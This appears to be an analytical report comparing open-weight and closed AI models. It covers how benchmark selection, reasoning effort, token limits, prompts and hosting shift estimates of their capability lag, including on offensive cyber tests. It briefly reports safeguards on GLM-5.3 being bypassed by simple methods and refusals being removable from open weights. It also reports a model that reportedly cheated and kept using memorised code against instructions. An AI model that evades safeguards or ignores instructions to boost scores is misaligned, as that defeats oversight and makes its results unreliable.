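A developer can make its model look better by choosing favourable benchmarks, testing rivals under worse settings, or publishing scores that nobody else can reproduce. The evidence from 2026 points mostly to the choice of benchmarks. Test settings matter too, but there is little sign of invented scores.

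### What the developers claimed

DeepSeek's description of V4 suggested a longer lag than its benchmark table did. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning and agent skills with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, which came out in November and December 2025, four to five months before V4. CAISI interpreted the table to mean that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

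CAISI's reading of the table in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is a little generous to DeepSeek. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on only eight of the 21 tests with scores for both, and GPT-5.4 on six of 17, with one tie. Some of its losses are tiny, such as 80.6% against 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so "about level" is a fair summary of the Opus 4.6 column. But DeepSeek also wrote that open models still trailed closed ones on coding tasks for agents. Its stated lag differs from CAISI's eight months by two to five months, and the difference reaches six months only under CAISI's reading of the table.

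Z.ai limited its claim for GLM-5.2 to standard coding benchmarks and "similar token consumption". If GLM-5.2 had been just short of Opus 4.8, it would have been 19 days behind Anthropic at coding. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private PortBench. GLM-5.2 also scored below Opus 4.6 when CAISI ran the public SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 was about four months old, so GLM-5.2 lagged by at least four months at coding under CAISI's settings.

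By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's table, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot said the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Fable 5, then 37 days old, was the only one of the three to beat Kimi K3 on most of the tests. Counting wins therefore gives a lag of 37 days, the same as Artificial Analysis's index and much shorter than Epoch AI's.

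### Which tests the tables include

Moonshot's 35 benchmarks consist of 12 on images, 12 on agent tasks, eight on coding and three on general knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 notes that none covers long documents, hacking, biology or chemistry, and that there is little mathematics. Outside testers found Kimi K3 weaker in some of these areas. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's first results put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the leading models in cyber. Even if every score in Moonshot's table is accurate, the table makes the model look closer to the frontier than it was.

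A count of wins also does not reflect the margins. A model that wins 19 tests by half a point each and loses 16 by ten points each has the lower average score.

Most of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI over V4 comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's table includes only two of CAISI's nine current benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. It does not include the three tests that account for most of V4's deficit, which cover hacking, program rewriting and abstract puzzles.

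DeepSeek had no access to PortBench, and it also left out four science and mathematics tests on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that DeepSeek hid its bad results.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, make the opposite complaint, that these three tests have a huge effect on CAISI's rating and can exaggerate the gap. But V4 scored 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6 on all three. The tests cover quite different skills, so a flaw in one would not remove the deficit.

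### Whether other testers get the same scores

The scores CAISI reproduced to check its setup suggest that developers' results on question-answering tests are reliable. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, it measured V4 at 90.4%, against 90.1% in DeepSeek's report. Its score for Opus 4.6 was also within half a point of the one in DeepSeek's table.

The two sources agree less well on SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to use tools.

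| Source | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's report | 80.6% | 80.8% | 0.2 |
| CAISI | 74% | 79% | 5 |

CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', and thinks its prompt, agent software and token budget are the likely reasons. V4 lost seven points and Opus 4.6 lost two, so the gap between them changed. Some of that difference may be chance, because V4's score has a margin of error of almost three points. The two scores in DeepSeek's table may also come from different setups. DeepSeek describes the agent software it used for V4 but not the software behind Opus 4.6's 80.8%.

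A developer's scores for a model can change from one report to the next. In DeepSeek's first report, V4 Pro scored 38.3% on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a smaller successor, V4 Pro scored 65.3% on what seems to be the same test. DeepSeek may have updated the model, the settings or the set of problems. The 27-point change is larger than the 16 points by which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.4 in the first report, so a reader who compared V4 Pro's new score with GPT-5.4's earlier one would find V4 Pro 11 points ahead.

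The same report lists V4.1 Flash at 74.2% on Deep-SWE, a coding test, just above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0%. This is weak evidence that V4.1 Flash has caught up with those two models, because its lead over Opus 5 is only 0.2 points and comes from one test that DeepSeek ran itself. On an independent security benchmark, V4.1 Flash scored 0.64, Opus 5 scored 0.69 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.68. That benchmark measures a different skill, so it doesn't refute DeepSeek's score, but the result fits the usual pattern.

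A model's score can differ even between reports from the same tester. On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Fifteen days later, its joint study with UK AISI reported 24% for the same model.

### Reasoning effort

Users can often choose how long a reasoning model thinks before it answers. DeepSeek's tests of V4 Pro in three modes show how much this choice affects scores.

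| Test | No thinking | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

Turning thinking off sharply lowers V4's mathematics scores and takes about seven points off its SWE-bench score. Raising the effort setting from High to Max adds about one point on three of the tests and 11 on the hardest. CAISI measured 73.6% for V4 on SWE-bench at maximum effort, the same score that DeepSeek measured with thinking off. CAISI's setup therefore seems to have lowered V4's score by about as much as turning thinking off does.

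A developer that ran its own model at maximum effort and its rivals' models at lower effort would make its lag look shorter. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have done this. It lists the settings for its American rivals as Max for Opus 4.6, xHigh for GPT-5.4 and High for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which look like the top settings for each.

However, models run at the same effort setting can do different amounts of work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's published tests at maximum effort, and that the model typically used many more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. On one word-puzzle test, Kimi K3 came third but cost more to run than Fable 5. He expects Kimi K3's benchmark scores to modestly overstate its relative ability, and puts it at least four months behind, with six as his best guess.

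Whether it is fair to test models at maximum effort depends on the purpose of the comparison. Maximum effort is the right setting for finding out what a model can do, which is what matters for most risks. A customer with a fixed budget would learn more from a comparison at equal cost, where Kimi K3 would look further behind.

### Limits on tokens and steps

A tester has to stop an agent at some point, and the limit can decide the result. CAISI limits agents to 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified and one million on PortBench. Each token the model writes counts as 1, and each new token it reads counts as 0.23. Every token it reads, including text it has read before, adds another 0.02.

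Even at 2%, the tokens an agent reads can use up most of its budget, because it rereads its whole history at every step. If it takes 200 steps and the history averages 100,000 tokens, it reads 20 million tokens, and 2% of that is 400,000, or four-fifths of the SWE-bench limit. DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps and a history of up to 512,000 tokens, so some attempts that succeeded in DeepSeek's tests could have run out of budget in CAISI's. CAISI doesn't say how often this happened, so it is only a plausible explanation for V4's lower score.

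Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of test settings directly on another benchmark, CTI-REALM, in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*. They tested 19 models that they class as open-weight and seven closed ones. In the benchmark, an agent reads a report on a hacking campaign, searches computer logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. The published version stops an agent after 70 messages. An agent that hits the limit gets zero for the whole task, including the stages it had already passed.

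DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller sibling of V4 Pro, hit the message limit on 12 of 50 tasks. With more messages allowed, it finished them all and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. With a limit of 70 messages, Kimi K3 scored highest, but its 0.01 lead over the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was too small to be meaningful. With a limit of 300, GLM-5.3-flash scored highest at 0.74, while Kimi K3 scored 0.72 and the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4.6, scored 0.71.

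The tight limit hurt open-weight models more often. Five of the seven closed models had finished every task under a lower limit and so didn't need a run at 300 messages, compared with only seven of the 19 open-weight models. If this is typical, tight limits make the measured lag longer, and CAISI's limits may have done so too.

The result at 300 messages doesn't prove that open-weight models had caught up, even on this benchmark. GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70 in a separate run, which would have put it third. Garg and colleagues also ran nearly every model at its default reasoning setting, so some closed models might have scored higher with more reasoning. They claim only that the best open-weight and closed models are level.

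### Agent software and prompts

The program that turns a model into an agent gives it tools, passes on the results and decides what stays in its history. CAISI uses the same simple agent for every model. Brand and Lambert object that developers train their models for more complex programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and that a simple agent with a fixed budget understates what the models can do. They cite the programming tool Bun, which developers moved to another programming language, changing a million lines of code. They want testers to use each model's preferred software and prompts.

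Better agent software would probably raise scores, but it might not shorten the lag, because closed models would gain too. Anthropic builds both Claude and Claude Code, so its models may lose more than most from a plain setup. DeepSeek's own coding agent was also simple, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The token budget or the prompt is therefore a better explanation for V4's lower score on SWE-bench than the simplicity of CAISI's agent. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones in real use, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

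The wording of a prompt can change a model's score as much as a new model version can. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a level of confidence. It gives no mathematical advice, so it may help mainly by making the answer easy for the grader to find. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME 2025. Even a 5% drop would have moved it from third to last among the five models in CAISI's table.

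DeepSeek also used a special mathematics prompt to ask V4 Pro to prove that its answer was correct, but only in Max mode. Some of the 11-point gain on Apex between High and Max may therefore come from the prompt rather than longer thinking.

A custom prompt gives a model an advantage. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its developer's prompt, which weakens the suspicion that CAISI set out to make the Chinese model look bad.

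### Compressed weights and outside hosts

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing each of its weights with fewer digits. Going from 16 bits per weight to eight halves the memory but introduces small rounding errors. CAISI ran an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. Reproducing Z.ai's published scores was partly a check that quantization had not seriously hurt the model's performance.

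Some developers compress their weights before publishing them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits each. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes.

Testers who don't have the hardware to run an open-weight model have to use a hosting company, and some hosts run the same model worse than others. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, says that knowing how far a host has compressed the weights isn't enough to predict performance. He thinks tool use is especially fragile, because developers train each model to request tools in a particular format and a host can easily get the format slightly wrong.

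Moonshot says on its Kimi developer site that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across hosts, so it published tests to check them. The checks in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* include long mathematics answers, which expose compression errors that short tests miss. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits if customers distrust other hosts, but anyone can run the published tests.

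There seems to be no good estimate of how many months bad hosting adds to the lag, but the effect could be large for agents. If a host spoils 1% of a model's tool requests and each spoiled request ruins the task, a task with 50 requests will fail about 40% of the time for that reason alone. If the host spoils 0.1% of requests, the task will fail about 5% of the time. A model can often notice a failed request and try again, so the real damage is probably smaller.

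Hosting errors can only make open-weight models look worse, and they probably affect private benchmarks most. To protect the questions, the owner of a private test may use an outside host instead of a Chinese developer's own service. CAISI avoided the problem for V4 and GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers. It couldn't do the same with Kimi K3 in July because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests on Kimi K3, citing its hosting setup, and based its overall cyber rating on a single benchmark.

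### One security benchmark, scored two ways

A model's test result depends on what the scorer counts. Garg and colleagues rescored the stored CTI-REALM runs with new metrics, without rerunning any agents, so any change is due to the scoring alone. The table gives each group's median score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stage | Open-weight, original | Closed, original | Open-weight, new | Closed, new |
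|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the attack techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Finding the right logs | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Running searches | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Writing the detection search | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Writing the detection rule | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Open-weight models lost their lead on two stages, naming techniques and running searches.

The original metric for naming techniques gives credit if the correct code appears anywhere in the model's output, including its reasoning, and doesn't penalize wrong codes. The new metric counts only the techniques named in the submitted rule. OpenAI and xAI encrypt their models' reasoning, so the original scorer couldn't find codes there, which may have lowered their scores. That can't fully explain their scores, because Opus 5 doesn't reveal its reasoning either and it scored 0.71 on the original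 metric.

The original metric for running searches requires at least two different searches that return results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra met this condition on 52% of tasks, but it tested its final search on every task, which is what the new metric checks. It averaged four searches per task, compared with almost 12 for GLM-5.3-flash, so the original metric had scored it lower for being efficient.

Three open-weight AI models do some of the grading for the new metrics. A bias towards open-weight models would have worked against the reversal, so these judges probably didn't cause it.

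The reversal is weaker evidence about the lag than it seems, because the lag concerns the best models and these are medians. The open-weight group includes several small models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, that would not be expected to compete with Opus 5. On the new metrics, the seven open-weight models with the highest overall scores have medians of 0.75 for naming techniques and 0.98 for running searches, slightly above the closed models' 0.70 and 0.96. This comparison favors the open-weight models, since it includes only the best of them but keeps all the closed models, including small ones. But the single best open-weight and closed models are also within 0.04 of each other on every new metric.

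The detection search matters more because it accounts for half of the benchmark's total score. The original metric grades only the results that the model pastes into its answer, without running the search. On that metric, the seven best open-weight models tied with the closed models at 0.50. When Garg and colleagues ran the searches and compared the events returned, the closed models led 0.71 to 0.66.

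### From points to months

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by 14 points a year, so a three-point error from test settings would change the estimated lag by about 2.6 months (3 / 14 × 12). That would be most of the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag.

A scoring error changes the measured lag only if it affects one side more than the other. An error on a single benchmark also shrinks when an index averages it with many others, so a three-point error in the index would usually require settings that affect several tests, or a model with very few results. Kimi K3's early score is a mild example of the second case. scaling01 calculated 155.5 from the first results, some of them Moonshot's own, while Epoch AI's September data lists 157.3. The difference of 1.8 points corresponds to about a month and a half.

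CAISI's SWE-bench result gives a rough idea of the size of a real error. Converted to odds, V4's extra loss relative to Opus 4.6 equals about 50 points on CAISI's rating scale, on which the American frontier rose by roughly 54 points a month. If the settings had hurt V4 by the same amount on every test, they would have added about a month to its eight-month lag.

The same error can change a lag based on release dates even more. A score three points higher would have cut Kimi K2.6's lag at release from 5.0 months to 2.4. If its score had been three points lower, the first closed model to score higher would probably have been GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months.

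## Tests of cyber capability

Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so an AI model that helps defenders can also help attackers. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer block misuse, and users can remove the model's trained refusals. Governments therefore test hacking ability separately from general capability.

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer expect to keep such abilities from malicious actors. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that fear of being watched had limited attackers' use of the best closed models, and that GLM-5.2 removed this deterrent because attackers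 can run it privately.

The UK's AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic.

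The argument works only for defenders who have access and act quickly. An organisation that takes six months to install updates gains little from a four-month lag. Even a finished fix can reach users too late to protect them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

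### Short tasks and long exercises

AISI tests models in two ways. The first uses narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. The July 2026 analysis used 70 of these tasks: 18 at the level of someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and eight at expert level. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

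The long exercises, called cyber ranges, are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps completed.

Small differences in reliability matter much more over a long exercise. If every step had to work the first time, a model that succeeded at 97% of steps would complete all 32 in 38% of runs, while one that succeeded at 90% would do so in 3%. Real models can retry, so this exaggerates the effect, but it shows how two models can score similarly on short tasks and very differently on a cyber range.

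The number of steps a model completes is a rough measure of progress. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes a range could still fail against a well-defended company.

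### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI matched the two open-weight models with closed ones on both kinds of test.

| Open-weight model | Match on short tasks | Match on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2, but V4 Pro's lag on the long exercise was probably longer. Sonnet 4.5 did better than V4 Pro and was not a leading model for hacking even when it came out, so closed models must have reached V4 Pro's level at least seven months earlier.

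AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found a similar pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It gave GLM-5.2 short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research, and the model did best on the short tasks.

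In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models released from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind. AISI didn't name those models or publish their scores, so outsiders can't check how similar the two comparisons were.

The token limit doesn't seem to explain the result on short tasks. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. It did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests.

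The US government's CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. CAISI combined results from ExploitBench, the CTF-Archive hacking challenges and two older benchmarks, using the same kind of statistical model as for its overall ratings. However, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on the CTF-Archive challenges, against 46% for Opus 4.6 in CAISI's earlier tests. The difference could be chance, but if GLM-5.2 was slightly weaker, the lag was at least four months.

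These comparisons also leave out cost. At the developers' listed prices, a full run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. One run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with V4 Pro, so comparing the models at equal token limits understates what V4 Pro can do for the same money.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. ExploitBench gives partial credit for how far a model gets towards a working attack. The table combines their results with the ExploitBench average for the US models, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

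| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

The assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but CAISI's other scores allow a rough estimate. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 57% on ExploitBench for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to its partners 100 days before Kimi K3's release. Kimi K3 scored well below that, so it was at least 3.3 months behind. It was probably ahead of Opus 4.6, because it beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated about level with Opus 4.6. If so, it was at most about 5.3 months behind.

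A model 44 points behind the leaders can have a lag this short because the leading closed models had just improved sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The US models in the joint test scored higher still, averaging 76%.

Kimi K3's one complete attack also suggests a lag of about three months. According to UK AISI, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, and it came out 84 days before Kimi K3. But a single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of completing at least one of ten attempts. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is better evidence, and by that measure it is well below the leaders.

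Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in one piece of software. The other models' ratings are based on more tasks and a wider range of skills, so Kimi K3's rating has a larger margin of error and reflects a narrower sample of hacking. The models finished in the same order in the long exercise, with the US models first and GLM-5.2 last, so the ranking seems sound even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

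### Safeguards switched off

AISI and CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off. These safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they are on in the public versions. Leaving them on would have made the US models look weaker, because a model would fail a task if a safeguard blocked the request, even if it had the skill. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI says it left the models' own trained refusals in place.

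The results therefore compare what the models can do, which can differ from what the public can get them to do. In a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI used the publicly available versions with their safeguards on. GLM-5.2 never refused in sessions of up to 300 turns. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either.

If the filters on a closed model work well, the public may not get its hacking abilities until an open-weight model matches them. Ordinary defenders may also have to wait, because the filters may block legitimate requests that look like attacks. The lag would then give preparation time mainly to organisations with special access.

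No filter is perfect, so some attackers may get help from closed models earlier. Fasano and colleagues report that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, and more skilled methods might still get past Claude's safeguards.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3's scores show how much the measured gap depends on the benchmark. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures.

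| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is close to saturated, so the tie on that test is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up. On the other two tests, which are further from saturation, GLM-5.3 scored clearly below Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 was much closer to the older Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. Mythos Preview was 129 days old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the lag on this measure was 4.2 months. CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind.

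On a second Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. The number of successes is small, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 had surpassed the closed models of February. Anthropic has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is capable, because it has argued that open-weight releases like this one are dangerous, but it also has a commercial interest in its own models looking better.

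Irregular's results on long scenarios look less favourable. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. The lag can't be put at exactly eight months, because later closed models were part of the same progression, but the gap is another sign that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks.

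Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often remembered the code it was examining. In a test that involved finding flaws planted in open-source software, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. In separate tests, the model kept using remembered code after Irregular told it not to. Closed models also use remembered code, so scores are less reliable for both GLM-5.3 and closed models.

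### Why the estimates differ

Two other estimates of the lag are longer than CAISI's. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many security benchmarks in the same way as Epoch's general index. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, gives a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model.

The Lyptus study applies METR's time-horizon method to seven security benchmarks. The tasks take a skilled human from five seconds to almost seven hours, and all have a clear goal and a checkable answer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For the leading closed models of February 2026, it was just over three hours, and it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5's lag was also 5.7 months. If Lyptus measured the lag along this trend, GLM-5 could handle tasks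 about half as long as the leading closed models could.

| Source | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Short tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long exercises | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of benchmarks | 6–7 |

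AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months, although the model, the tester and the date are the same. So task length alone can explain a difference as large as the one between CAISI and Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's long exercises and Irregular's scenarios, but as of June 2026 most of its roughly 15 benchmarks tested how well models build attacks.

The date Epoch AI counted back from may explain more of its disagreement with CAISI. Epoch AI published its figure of six to seven months on 16 October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Counting back from the announcement gives mid-January to mid-February, when Opus 4.6 came out. Counting back from publication gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counted from publication, GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when it was announced, and the disagreement almost disappears.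 Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview fits the later date better.

The measured lag also depends on whether a study compares the trailing model with a particular model or with a trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in April, so a model that equalled it in August would be four months behind Mythos Preview but three months ahead of the trend. Lyptus's data ended in February 2026, before Mythos Preview's jump, so its estimate isn't affected.

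Token limits can greatly affect a score. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the study's doubling rate. The lag would change only if extra tokens helped GPT-5.3 Codex more than GLM-5. AISI's check with 20 times as many tokens suggests that extra tokens help both sides about equally on short tasks, at least for the models it tested.

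The estimates also share evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's published results, two benchmarks that Lyptus ran, and scores from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CAISI and AISI work together. CAISI's ratings, the Kimi K3 assessment and Epoch AI's index all use ExploitBench, so a flaw in it would affect all three.

### Learning from the outputs of other models

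The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results are explained by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its models' outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. Kimi K3 could then have learned general skills, programming and tool use without learning to build attacks.

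The results for individual models don't show the longer lag in cyber than overall that we would expect if this is a general problem for followers. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but about four months behind in cyber. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out, which is in the middle of the range for its cyber lag, roughly 3.3 to 5.3 months. Its cyber lag looks unusually long only when compared with its 37-day lag on Artificial Analysis's index.

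Epoch AI puts the average lag in cyber at six to seven months. Its overall average is four months if a statistical tie counts as catching up, which seems to support the suggestion that the lag is longer in cyber. If ties don't count, the overall average rises to six months, leaving little difference.

The best evidence of distillation is the contrast between Kimi K3's results on defence and attack. It was about level with the best closed models on CTI-REALM, where models write rules for detecting attacks, but far behind them on ExploitBench, where models build attacks. Closed models' filters are more likely to block work on attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would learn less about attack than defence. But writing detection rules is also closer to ordinary programming, at which Kimi K3 is strong, so the contrast could have appeared without distillation.

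The Decoder also notes that AISI had to switch off the US models' safeguards to see their full abilities. This shows that such outputs would be hard to collect from the public versions, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's other outputs.

GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence against a lasting weakness. Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The AI vendor EvoLink, citing Z.ai's own table, reports that the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The joint British and American test of GLM-5.2 also produced the lower figure, and Anthropic's tests confirm that GLM-5.3 was much stronger at this kind of work.

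GLM-5.2 was much better at building attacks than the earlier model, released two months before, and it did not need a new base model to improve. Developers behind the leaders may start with fewer examples of hacking to train on, but Z.ai quickly made up much of the difference. Developers can apparently train models for this ability because a program can automatically check whether an attack worked.

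## Withheld models and delayed weights

DeepSeek's R1 came out 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. But OpenAI had an early form of o1-preview, known as Q*, by November 2023, as Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get*. Counting from then would put R1 14 months behind. Nobody outside OpenAI can say when Q* became as good as o1-preview, so the true lag could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

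Nearly every estimate of the lag counts from public release dates, because outsiders can look them up for every model, but even these dates can be ambiguous. Epoch AI, which warns that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025 for OpenAI's o3. Kimi K2.5, the first open-weight model to pass o3 on Epoch AI's index, came out 13.2 months after the December date and 9.4 months after the April one.

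### Possible dates for the clock

A measurement of the lag could start when the leading developer finishes training a model, first uses it internally, gives it to selected customers or releases it to everyone. It could end when the follower reaches any of the same stages, or when anyone can download the follower's weights.

These dates can be far apart. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Selected partners got access 42 days later, on 7 April, for defensive security work only. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that the model went to about 150 organisations. Anthropic decided against a general release. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so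 Fable 5 was not a late release of Mythos Preview.

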